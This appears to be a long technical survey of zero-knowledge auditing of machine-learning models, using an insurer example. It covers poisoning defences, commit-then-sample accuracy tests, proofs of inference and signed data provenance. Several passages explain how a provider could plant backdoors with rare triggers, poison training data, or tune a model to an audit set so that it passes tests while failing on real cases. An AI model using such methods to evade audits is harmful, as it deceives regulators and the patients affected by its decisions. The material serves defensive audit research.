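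The proof establishes that the dataset S passes the chosen test T. To conclude that S contains no poison, the auditor has to assume that T rejects every poisoned dataset. Sun and Zhang do not state this assumption or give evidence for it. They also do not specify the test, its threshold or the clean reference set for comparison. Their experiments cover only the presence and absence of records.

The strength of the cryptography does not make up for a weak test. Let β be the chance that a poisoned dataset passes T when the provider computes T honestly. The chance that it gets an accepted proof is then at most about

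β + 2^−λ,

where 2^−λ, the chance of forging a proof, is negligible, so the total is almost exactly β. If the test misses one poisoned dataset in ten, so does the proof. Against a provider that tries out the test beforehand and submits only data that pass, β is 1.

Sun and Zhang's protocol can support only the claim that a named test gave a named result on the committed data. They also suggest that proving the training procedure shows that nobody implanted a backdoor, and they expect the provider to release its random seeds. But a released seed only shows which random numbers the provider used. The provider could still have chosen them, and Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor requires only that choice.

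### A vote that a few records cannot overturn

An auditor can also require a training method that limits the damage poison can do, without anyone having to find it. The auditor writes the method into Train, and the proof shows that the provider followed it. Confidential-PROFITT, a system that Allen and colleagues list beside ZKAudit, applies this approach to a fairness requirement for decision trees. The required method could also be a *certified defence*, which comes with a mathematical guarantee against poisoning.

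Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published an early guarantee of average accuracy under data poisoning in 2017. It holds even if an attacker adds a limited number of examples, assuming the clean training data and the test data come from similar distributions. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, point out that such a guarantee does not apply to any specific input. A patient whose claim the insurer has denied therefore cannot use it to tell whether poisoned data changed that decision.

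Levine and Feizi's method is the voting defence mentioned earlier, and it gives a separate guarantee for each answer. In full, it works as follows:

1. A fixed function h turns each training record t into a whole number. With k parts, the record goes into part h(t) mod k.
2. The provider trains one model on each part, with no access to the others.
3. To answer a question, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

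Suppose an insurer splits its training data into 50 parts and trains one model on each, and the models vote 34 to 16 to approve a claim. Each planted record can switch at most one vote, which cuts the lead of 18 by two. Nine switches would tie the vote at 25 to 25, so the approval can withstand nine planted records if ties go to "approve" and eight if they go to "deny". In general, the number of planted records a decision can withstand is half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting 1 from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

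Deleting a record also affects only one part. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the new version may go into a different part. A vote of 34 to 16 therefore withstands nine planted or deleted records, but only four altered ones.

The part a record goes into must depend only on the record itself. If the insurer assigned records to parts in rotation, adding one record at the top of the list would push every other record into the next part and could change all 50 models. For the same reason, Levine and Feizi sort the records within each part before training and use the part's number as the random seed. This also prevents the provider from choosing the order or the seed.

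An auditor can apply the guarantee to the dataset the provider actually used. If at most nine of its records were planted, an ensemble trained without them would have given the same answer. This holds for every input, including a claim that contains a backdoor's trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not be able to fool a model trained on clean data.

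The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), and photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The last column of the table gives the number of planted or deleted images the ensemble can tolerate and still be guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
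|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger lead, but it also weakens each model, so the models disagree more often. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 reduced both accuracy and tolerance. To withstand the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble would need a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on at most about 0.2% of the data. That may be possible for classifying digits, but a language model trained on such a small share of its data would be much worse.

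If an attacker can change only labels, the results are much better. In a variant of the method, every model can learn general features from all the images but uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this variant was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 flipped labels. The guarantee fails if the attacker can also tamper with the images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved the guarantee somewhat by using each record in several models in a controlled way. But there may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to answer a question correctly, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting over separate parts is within a constant factor of the best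 possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

### What a proof of the vote would add

Without a proof, a patient has to trust the insurer's report of the vote. An insurer could train all 50 models on the same data, so that they almost always agree, and then advertise a tolerance of nearly 25. A zero-knowledge proof could rule this out by showing that every committed record went into the part that h assigns to it, that each committed model was trained on its own part, and that these models produced the votes behind the patient's decision. The patient would learn the decision and its tolerance but nothing about the records or the weights.

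The training proof need not be much longer than an ordinary model's, since each record still goes into only one model, and the provider could prove the 50 training runs in parallel. But each decision would require a proof for 50 models instead of one.

None of the proofs of training described earlier is for an ensemble of this kind. The closest is *ZKBoost*, which also proves the training of many models whose outputs are combined. But each of its trees is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so one planted record can influence every tree, and a proof of correct training gives no comparable guarantee against poisoning.

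A proved vote would protect patients against a limited number of records planted by outsiders. Suppose a clinic adds nine false claims to the insurer's data. Removing them would take nine deletions from the committed dataset, so a vote of 34 to 16 would have had the same outcome without them, barring a tie. Neither the insurer nor the auditor has to know which claims were false.

If the insurer itself falsified 1,000 records, the true dataset is far outside this range. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but it compares the committed dataset only with others that differ from it by a few records, and these contain about as many false records. Poisoning may even improve the certificate. An insurer that puts enough false records into every part can get all 50 models to deny a claim. The vote is then 50 to 0, and the proof correctly shows that about 25 planted or deleted records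 could not have changed the decision.

The auditor also needs a reason to believe that outsiders planted no more than nine records. A count of records by source might provide one, though the vote cannot. If the insurer proves that no clinic contributed more than nine records, no single clinic could have planted enough to change a decision with a lead of 18 votes. The insurer could also put all of a clinic's records in the same part. A dishonest clinic could then change only one vote, however many records it falsified, and a vote of 34 to 16 would withstand nine dishonest clinics. Neither method works if a clinic can submit records under another clinic's name or if the insurer can invent clinics.

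## When does passing a test say anything about the deployed model?

An auditor who cannot check whether the training data are true can test the finished model instead. Suppose a regulator collects 1,000 past insurance claims with known correct decisions, and the insurer proves in zero knowledge that its committed model gets 990 of them right. The proof covers only those 1,000 claims, but the regulator wants to know how the model will treat the claims that patients file next year.

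For a model h and an audit set S, the *measured error* is the share of examples in S that h gets wrong, here 1%. The *true error* is the probability that h gets an example wrong if it is drawn at random from the population S represents. A provider can prove the measured error because S is a finite list that both sides hold, but it can't prove the true error this way because the population includes next year's claims, which nobody has yet.

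The two numbers are usually close if the test examples had no influence on the model. But an insurer that gets the 1,000 claims beforehand could build a model that stores their correct decisions and denies every other claim, and its measured error would be zero. Luck and colleagues trained a model on specially prepared data. The model scored over 99% in an audit and under 30% on fresh samples from the same population. A proof of training would not have exposed this. The attack also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set.

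### A sound proof of too weak a statement

Knowledge soundness guarantees only the relation in the proof, and this relation names one particular audit set. Luck and colleagues write f for the check inside the proof and F for the property the auditor cares about. For accuracy with an error limit t:

- f(h, S) = 1 if the measured error on S is at most t.
- F(h) = 1 if the true error is at most t.

They describe the gap as a game. The auditor draws an audit set and shows it to the provider, who then chooses a training set and a model. The provider wins if the model passes f, fails F and serves the provider's purpose, which for an insurer might be denying more than 90% of claims. An auditor who treats passing f as evidence that the model passes F assumes that no provider can win this game.

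Luck and colleagues checked nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, usually because nothing stops the provider from choosing the test data or seeing them too early. They stress that the cryptography in these schemes is not broken.

Three of the six are vulnerable as published. Confidential-PROFITT measures a decision tree's fairness on the provider's own training data and assumes that the provider commits to that data honestly. In P2NIA, the provider generates synthetic records from its training data and sends them to the auditor with the model's answers, so it controls the test data and could also make up the answers. Confidential-DPproof, which certifies private training, likewise depends on data the provider picks.

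The other three certify accuracy: Zhang and colleagues' scheme for decision trees, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for an older type of classifier. The papers do not specify when the provider first sees the test data, and they suggest using public datasets, which a provider can study in advance.

Three schemes withstand the attack. In one, by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set. The client reveals the test set only after both have paid a deposit. A provider that fails to prove the promised accuracy, or refuses to try, loses its deposit. The other two, OATH and FairProof, certify fairness and keep checking after deployment. But the formal guarantees of all three schemes cover only the examples they check, not the population.

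To close that gap, Luck and colleagues define a secure audit. The commitment must be binding, and the audit must reveal nothing about the model except that it passed. A model that satisfies F must pass with high probability. If a provider passes, an extractor must be able, with high probability, to recover from the provider a committed model that satisfies a property slightly weaker than F. The property must be weaker because no sample of practical size can reliably distinguish a true error of 5% from one of 5.001%.

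### Commit, then sample

Their protocol, *commit-then-sample*, meets this definition:

1. The provider commits to its model h and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n fresh examples at random from the population, each independently of the others, and reveals them.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's measured error on these examples is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck in the draw.

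Let Xᵢ be 1 if the model gets the i-th example wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average of the Xᵢ is the measured error, and the mean of each Xᵢ is the true error ℓ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its mean:

P(|measured error − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²).

The exponent comes from multiplying n separate factors. For any s > 0, the chance that the measured error is too high by at least δ is at most

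exp(−snδ) · E[exp(s(X₁ − ℓ))] · … · E[exp(s(Xₙ − ℓ))],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws. Hoeffding showed that each of the n averages is at most exp(s²/8), so the whole product is at most exp(−snδ + ns²/8). This is smallest at s = 4δ, where it equals exp(−2nδ²). The chance of an error that is too low by δ has the same limit, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

The bound can be written as a product only if the Xᵢ are independent, so the provider has to commit to h before seeing the examples. If it chose h afterward, every Xᵢ would depend on all the examples through h, and the inequality would no longer apply.

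The audit wrongly fails a good model, with a true error of at most t, only if the measured error is more than δ too high. It wrongly passes a bad model, with a true error above t + 2δ, only if the measured error is more than δ too low. Each mistake has a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, 2nδ² = 2 · 10,000 · 0.0004 = 8, so this bound is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.00067. The bound is the same for n = 40,000 and δ = 0.01.

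With an error limit of t = 5%, these sample sizes give the following guarantees:

| Fresh examples | δ | Highest measured error that passes | True error after a pass is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | 7% |
| 160,000 | 0.005 | 5.5% | 6% |

Halving the margin requires four times as many examples, and the provider has to run the model on each inside the proof.

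A risk of 0.00067 is small for one audit but far larger than cryptographers normally accept. If the insurer could submit the same bad model 1,000 times under new commitments, its chance of passing at least once could be as high as 49%. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or draw more examples. With δ = 0.02, about 112,000 examples reduce the risk to 2^−128, the usual limit on the chance of a forged proof.

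The bound holds for every model h, whatever data the provider used. Even if the insurer invented its whole dataset or set the weights by hand, a pass means a true error of at most t + 2δ. An auditor who only wants to know the average accuracy therefore needs neither a proof of training nor a commitment to the data.

### Every audit needs new examples

The provider sees the audit set in step 2, so the auditor cannot reuse it for the provider's next model. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor could keep collecting fresh data, use multi-party computation to hide the examples during the audit, or test the model continuously on real users' queries.

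Fresh data can take a lot of work to prepare because someone has to determine the correct answers. If a doctor needs ten minutes to decide whether an insurer should pay a claim, 10,000 claims take about 1,700 hours. The regulator could save this work by taking the insurer's past decisions as correct, but then a model that copied the insurer's unfair denials would get a perfect score.

The auditor also has to draw the test examples from the right population. Suppose the regulator waits for the commitment and then draws 10,000 examples at random from a public benchmark of 50,000. The bound now limits the model's error on the benchmark, but the insurer could have trained the model to memorise the whole benchmark before committing. Drawing from old claims in the insurer's files has the same problem. Claims filed after the commitment are safer, because the insurer cannot have trained on them.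 Even then, the guarantee covers only claims like those in the sample, so it may fail if the insurer starts selling policies in another state or a new disease appears.

### A proved test score for a language model

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) proves a test score, despite its name, and applies commit-then-sample to language models. The auditor first chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The provider then fixes the equations for the proof and commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, and the provider proves the committed model's score on them. The score can be the usual measure of how badly the model predicts text, the gap between two groups of examples, or the result of a safety test.

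This proof covers only a forward pass, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long the provider trained the model. On one GPU, proving a forward pass on a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest, but the provider needs to do this only once per model.

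The team calculated these times by timing the individual operations separately on synthetic inputs and adding the results, not by timing a complete audit. At these rates, 10,000 texts would take one GPU five to seven days with the smaller models and about 15 days with the largest, though a provider could divide the texts among many GPUs.

The soundness theorem in *zkLLMPoT* guarantees that the score on the chosen texts is correct. To draw a conclusion about other texts, the auditor has to pick the test texts at random and use a score with a fixed minimum and maximum. The usual prediction loss has no upper limit, so a few very badly predicted texts could dominate the average, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. Scoring each answer as right or wrong avoids this problem.

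A good score on one kind of text can also hide a bad score on another. In results the team cites, further training on specialised text reduced a model's loss on biomedical articles from 1.32 to 0.99, but training of this kind raised the loss on the type of text the model was first trained on from 1.19 to 1.63.

### Fairness before and after deployment

Commit-then-sample also works for demographic parity, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, but it needs more examples. The auditor estimates two rates, each of which can be off by δ, so the gap can be off by 2δ. The model passes if its measured gap is at most t + 2δ, and a pass means that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. The probability of a wrong result is at most

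4·exp(−2mδ²),

where m is the number of examples from the smaller group.

If a minority files 10% of all claims, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 1,000 of theirs. For δ = 0.02, the formula then gives 1.8, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. To get below 0.001, the auditor needs about 10,400 claims from each group and should sample the groups separately. Demographic parity compares only the model's own decisions, so the auditor doesn't need the correct decision for each claim, and this audit can take less work than one for accuracy. A provider that knows the audit set can manipulate this measure too. Luck and colleagues produced models with a gap close to 0 in the audit and close to 1, the largest possible, on other data.

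OATH begins with a similar test before deployment, on a dataset that either the provider or the auditor supplies. If the provider supplies it, the result is not reliable. After deployment, the auditor receives commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers, and the provider must later prove in zero knowledge that the answers were fair overall and came from the certified model. This measures fairness for the people who used the system, assuming that the provider, the customers and the auditor do not collude. Otherwise, the provider could submit queries from friendly customers to balance the statistics.

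FairProof gives each customer a personal certificate, based on the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. The provider proves what the model decided for that customer and that the decision reaches a certain level on a fairness scale. There is no audit set for the provider to prepare for, but the certificates can't be used to check the model before it goes into use.

### A trigger too rare to appear

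Commit-then-sample limits a model's average error but lets the provider choose where the errors fall. An insurer whose best model makes mistakes on 2% of claims could train it to wrongly deny another 3% and still meet a 5% limit. Those denials could all fall on one small group, such as patients with a particular expensive disease. If the auditor suspects this, it can draw a separate sample from that group or set a separate limit on wrongful denials.

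This does not work for a backdoor, because only the person who planted it knows which inputs to test. Suppose the trigger is a combination of billing codes that occurs in one claim per million. The chance that it appears at least once among 10,000 random claims is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Even if an input that triggers the backdoor appeared in the test, it would add only one error to the 700 the model may make. The backdoor raises the true error by 0.0001 percentage points, while the audit with 10,000 examples leaves a tolerance of four percentage points above t.

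The auditor would need to sample three million claims for a 95% chance of drawing at least one with the trigger. At ten minutes each, determining the correct decisions would take 500,000 hours, and one unexplained error among so many decisions would hardly attract attention. A larger sample would not help if the trigger never occurs in ordinary claims. Anyone who knows the trigger could still add it to claims as often as they like, so its frequency in ordinary claims is a poor guide to the damage it could do.

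### Looking at the weights' surroundings

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, published in June 2026, proposes a certificate that needs no test set and is meant to detect some of the models that pass accuracy tests with a backdoor inside. It is based on *sharpness*, the most that the training error can rise when someone changes the weights slightly. For weights w, a largest allowed change ρ and the training error L, the sharpness is

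max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε of length at most ρ.

Suppose two models have one weight each, and both weights are at the value that minimizes error. If the first model's error rises by half the square of any change in its weight, a change of 0.1 adds 0.005, while the same change adds 0.5 to the second model's error if that rises 100 times as steeply. In experiments, models at flatter minima, like the first, usually perform better on new data.

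A single sharpness measurement can be misleading, because the average over all the training data may look flat even if the error rises steeply for some records, and because a model can lie in a small flat spot surrounded by steep slopes. Directional sharpness moves the weights in a few small steps, each calculated from a small random batch of training data, and measures the sharpness after every step. A model in a wide flat region stays there, so its sharpness remains stable, while a model in a narrow one soon reaches a slope. In the tests, this revealed overfitted models and models with planted backdoors that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had not revealed.

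The provider can calculate the values inside a zero-knowledge proof. For VGG-11, an image classifier, this took 89 minutes. Proving all 150 training passes would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours, about 80,000 times as long.

However, L is the error on the committed records, and the certificate's threat model excludes forged datasets. If an insurer had invented the records, a good value could mean only that the model fits them stably. The link between flatness and performance on new data is also an observed correlation, so the certificate cannot guarantee a maximum error as commit-then-sample does. It cannot detect every backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues constructed some that no efficient test can find.

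### From the audited model to the answer a customer gets

An audit result applies to the weights inside one commitment, while a customer sees only an answer. In a *proof of inference*, the provider shows that the answer came from those weights:

- Public: the commitment com_h from the audit, the customer's input x and the answer y.
- Hidden: the weights h and the random value inside the commitment.
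- Check: com_h opens to h, and y = h(x).

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November. FlashProve would let outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. It is also meant to expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who changes the output before it reaches the user.

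*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One GPU could then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check on ordinary processors.

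Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A provider that needs 100 GPUs to serve its customers would need roughly 7,200 more to prove every answer. Proving a random selection would take much less GPU time. If 5% of answers came from a different model and an auditor picked 100 answers after the provider sent them, the chance of missing all the substitutions would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At the measured speed, one GPU could prove 100 answers of 1,024 tokens in about 16 minutes. But a patient whose answer the auditor did not pick would have no proof for that decision.

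The FlashProve team proved the protocol's soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them.

Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*. Like most proofs of training, FlashProve covers whole-number arithmetic, while the provider normally serves a floating-point model. If two possible next words have almost the same probability, the two versions may choose different ones, and the rest of the answer then diverges. An honest provider would then have no valid proof for the answer it sent. The proofs in *zkLLMPoT* also use a whole-number copy of the weights, so a certified score applies to that copy and not exactly to the model customers use.

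Song proposes recording the floating-point computation and later proving randomly chosen parts of it, each within a small allowance for rounding. This leaves the serving software unchanged, but it cannot guarantee that the whole answer is correct. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words and word pieces in every answer and still pass. In an insurer's letter, changing a single word could turn an approval into a denial. Lowering that limit from one half to one tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove, and a one-word change could still pass.

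A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced an output, even if those weights are flawed. If a backdoor makes the audited model deny an insurance claim that contains its trigger, the insurer can still give a valid proof that the model denied the claim. The patient can then at least hold the insurer to that model, because the insurer can no longer blame the denial on other software.

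## Who can vouch for where the data came from and whether they are true?

No proof about the committed data can show that a patient's care really cost $3,000. The number looks the same whether a clinic billed it or the insurer made it up, so somebody has to ask the clinic.

A regulator could check a patient's record with the clinic, but it would have to name the patient, and the insurer was supposed to keep its patients secret from the regulator. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proves that no protocol can avoid this problem in every case. Some checks that depend on an outside source of answers are impossible in zero knowledge, but they become possible if the source signs its answers.

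### Why the checker has to learn the secret

Chiesa and colleagues call the outside source an *oracle*. It might be a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. In one of their examples, a company has designed a drug molecule and wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. The partner would need a sample to run the tests itself, and the sample would reveal the structure.

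The proof replaces the molecules with a table. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and 0 means the molecule passes. The entries are independent coin flips. With 20 tests and 2²⁰ rows, a given row is all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the table has one such row on average, but about 37% of tables have none. The prover claims to know an all-zero row.

Suppose a protocol could prove this without revealing the row. A cheater could then use it on a table that has no such row:

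1. The cheater picks any row w and pretends that all its entries are 0.
2. It runs the honest prover's program. When the program looks up row w, the cheater feeds it zeros, and it answers all other lookups truthfully.
3. The verifier therefore receives the same messages as from an honest prover whose row w really is all zeros.

The verifier can look up entries in the real table, but the honest and dishonest cases differ only in row w. It cannot tell them apart unless it looks up that row, and to do that it must know w, which was the secret.

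Giving the verifier more time does not help, and neither does *debate*, a proposed method for overseeing AI in which a second prover challenges the first. If both provers know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only the first knows it, the verifier could run the second prover's program itself, which would turn a private debate into the kind of protocol that cannot exist.

The theorem holds in the random oracle model, where the source's answers are independent random bits, and it shows only that some checks are impossible. Applying it to the truth of training data is an inference that Chiesa and colleagues do not make. A clinic's files are not random, and a regulator can reject a cost of −$5,000 without asking anyone. But an ordinary bill is similarly hard to check. If two versions of the clinic's files differ only in one patient's entry, a regulator that never asks about that patient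 cannot tell which is real.

### How signed records work

The clinic uses a secret key to compute a digital signature σ on a record x. Anyone can use the matching public key, vk, to check that σ belongs to x. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new record. A *signed record* is a record together with a valid signature.

The regulator no longer has to ask the clinic, but it still may not see the records. The insurer therefore proves in zero knowledge that it holds valid signatures:

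1. The regulator confirms which public keys belong to real clinics and publishes the list.
2. When a clinic treats a patient, it signs the whole record and sends it to the insurer.
3. The insurer commits to the records before training.
4. The insurer proves that h = Train(S, r) and that, for every record x in S, it holds a signature σ that passes Verify(vk, x, σ) for some key vk on the list.

The regulator doesn't learn what the records contain or which clinic signed each one. Chiesa and colleagues proved that a construction of this type works for every check that relies on an outside source, if collision-resistant hash functions exist. If a prover could pass with an invented answer, the extractor could recover a forged signature from that prover, which the signature scheme makes infeasible.

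Signatures would stop several of the tricks described earlier. The insurer could not add the record (3,−5) unless a clinic signed it. It could not shuffle costs among patients, because each signature covers a patient's cost and conditions together. A limit on records per clinic would also become meaningful, since a clinic could not submit records under another clinic's name and the insurer could not invent clinics. If a court later opened the dataset, the signature on a false record would show whose key had signed it, which would make it harder for the insurer and the clinic to blame each other.

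Every copy of a signed record has a valid signature, so each record needs a serial number, and the proof must also check that no number appears twice. A clinic's signature does not cover fields that the insurer adds later. If the insurer labels a genuine claim "deny", that label needs its own signature, perhaps from an independent doctor.

A million records would require a million signature checks inside the proof. A clinic could reduce this work by building a Merkle tree over its records and signing only the root. The insurer would then prove that each record belongs to a signed tree.

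### A data owner's list

The Delft thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* uses a published commitment instead of signatures. It starts with a bank that licenses customer data to a financial technology firm and, after a data breach, suspects the firm of training a model on records it had no right to use. To prove this, the bank would have to disclose the records, which might violate European data protection law.

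In the proposed protocol, the bank posts a commitment to its records on a public ledger before training begins. The firm commits to its own training data and later proves that it trained correctly. For each training record, it also proves whether the record is on the bank's list. The auditor checks all of this without seeing any records.

The same check could serve a regulator who wants every training record to come from an approved list. If the firm alters a record by one cent, it no longer matches the list. This helps a firm that is hiding stolen data but hurts one that must show that all its data are approved.

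The thesis tests the protocol on credit card data with up to 23 features per customer, using linear and logistic regression. Proving one training step took up to about 3 seconds. The membership check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the dataset's size. Checking 100,000 records would therefore add 2 gigabytes and seven and a half minutes.

However, the protocol doesn't check that the training proof and the membership check use the same data. The training proof uses one commitment for each column, such as income or age, while the membership check uses one for each row, or customer. A dishonest firm could commit to approved customers in the rows and train on different numbers in the columns, and both proofs would be valid. The thesis names this as the most urgent problem for future work.

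Even without the gap, the bank's list would show only which records the bank had authorised. If the bank had entered a wrong income, the list would include it.

### A signed dataset without a proof of training

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, propose a much faster way to link a language model to approved data. An authority such as a hospital, which they assume to be honest, puts each dataset into a hash tree. It then signs a short description containing the root, an identifier and some attributes, such as "cancer" or "female". The provider fine-tunes a public model on the dataset and commits to the change in its weights, ΔW. When a user asks a question, the provider sends an answer with a proof of four facts:

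- The authority signed the committed description of the dataset.
- ΔW is the difference between the new weights and the original ones.
- The provider correctly multiplied ΔW by a list of random-looking numbers v and added up the products, which gives a short fingerprint of the change.
- A hash ties the committed description to this question and this answer.

None of these checks repeats any of the training. Suppose a model has two weights, (2, 5), and fine-tuning on the hospital's data changes them to (2.3, 4.9). Then ΔW is (0.3, −0.1), and with v = (7, 4) the fingerprint is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7. If the provider instead trains on poisoned data and gets (1, 7), ΔW is (−1, 2) and the fingerprint is −7 + 8 = 1. In both cases, the provider can prove all four facts using the same signed description.

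Namazi and colleagues say a valid proof implies that the approved dataset influenced the model. But their formal definition of soundness counts a proof as forged only if it relies on a description that the authority never signed. If a provider receives a signed dataset but trains on something else, its proof does not count as forged under this definition. The proof also does not show that the committed weights produced the answer, since it only hashes the answer together with the question.

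ZKPROV is fast because it does not prove the training computation. For models with 8 to 32 layers, Namazi and colleagues report proving times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, although their comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. They suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen and a proof of inference. An auditor who wants to know which data shaped the model would need the proof of training, with all the computation it requires. ZKPROV would add the authority's signature on the dataset.

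### From the database to the training set

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest using a system called vSQL for the database proof they would add to ZKAudit. They would also use a general-purpose proof tool, such as RISC Zero, to show that the provider converted the query results into training data as agreed.

A correct query returns every matching record. If the insurer proves that its dataset contains the result of the query "all claims filed in Ohio in 2025", it cannot have left out any matching claims from the database it committed to. Signatures on individual records cannot show this, because a missing record has no signature to check. But an insurer that runs its own database can delete claims before committing to it, so the proof is more useful if another party, such as a state claims register, publishes the commitment.

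When records are signed, the proof must also cover their conversion into training data. A clinic signs a bill with dates, codes and dollar amounts, but the model trains on a few numbers derived from it. The proof therefore has to show that the signature on the original bill is valid and that the agreed conversion produced those numbers. Otherwise, the insurer could enter a genuine $4,000 bill as $3,000.

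### When one person has ten records

Knowing whom a record belongs to also matters for a privacy guarantee. To train a model with differential privacy, a provider usually limits how much each record can change the weights. If the slope for a record is longer than a limit C, the provider shortens it to length C, which is called *clipping*. With C = 5, a slope of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The provider then averages the slopes in the batch and adds random noise in proportion to C to hide any one record's contribution.

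Confidential-DPproof proves in zero knowledge that a provider followed this procedure. *VeriDP*, by Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, proves each step separately and merges the proofs into one certificate of about 4 kilobytes, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Proving 20 batches took 53 seconds for a network with about 100,000 weights and 86 minutes for one with 11 million. In VeriDP, the provider picks the secret number used to generate the noise, so it could try many numbers and keep the best. The paper recommends a public log and a beacon value to make this harder.

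Even if the provider adds the noise correctly, both systems count records rather than people. The VeriDP paper defines one individual's data as a single training example, but a patient who has filed ten claims may have ten examples in the dataset.

Let D₀ be the dataset with all ten of the patient's records, D₁ the dataset with nine of them, and so on down to D₁₀, which has none. The guarantee applies to each removal, so for any outcome of training,

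P(outcome | D₀) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome | D₁) ≤ e^(2ε) · P(outcome | D₂) ≤ … ≤ e^(10ε) · P(outcome | D₁₀).

For ε = 1, one record can make an outcome at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For all ten records together, the bound is ε = 10, or a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. If a snooper thinks there is a 1% chance that the patient's data are in the dataset, seeing the model could raise this to at most 2.7% with one record, or 99.6% with ten. The actual leak may be much smaller, but for ten records the certificate does not rule out a large one.

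VeriDP's guarantee also includes a small allowance δ for outcomes that break the bound. Over ten removals, it grows to

δ · (1 + e + e² + … + e⁹) ≈ 12,800 · δ.

If δ is one in 100,000 for a single record, it becomes about 13% for this patient.

A provider can also cause this problem deliberately by copying a patient's record, as Luck and colleagues point out. Ten copies in the same batch can shift the weights ten times as much as one, while the noise stays the same. The proof remains valid because every copy is in the committed dataset and the provider clipped each one correctly.

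As a possible remedy, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a separate key. The provider would then prove that every training record carries an individual's signature. They leave it to future work to make this efficient and to prove that it withstands other kinds of forged data.

Such a scheme would need at least two more checks. The proof would have to show that no key appears twice, or the provider could still use copies of one signed record. Someone independent of the provider would also have to ensure that each person has only one key. Otherwise, an insurer could create ten keys for one patient and present that patient as ten people.

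If patients have several genuine claims, the insurer could instead combine each patient's claims into one record, or add up the slopes for all of a patient's records and clip the total. It could also allow up to ten records per patient and train with ε = 0.1 per record, which gives ε = 1 per patient but requires more noise. All three options depend on knowing which records belong to the same person.

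### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone with the clinic's secret key signed a record. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret. In practice, a nurse may mistype a diagnosis, a patient may lie about smoking, or a thief may copy the key. The insurer could also pay a clinic to sign false bills. A clinic that wants to poison the model can sign every poisoned claim, and all of them will pass the signature check.

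A device that signs its data can still sign false data. A thermometer with a built-in signing key, for example, will sign a reading of a high fever if someone holds it against a hot cup.

An auditor can make such fraud harder by requiring several signatures, for example from the clinic and the patient. Namazi and colleagues use signatures that several authorities can combine into a single short one, so extra signers need not make the proof larger. But the signers can still make the same mistake or collude.

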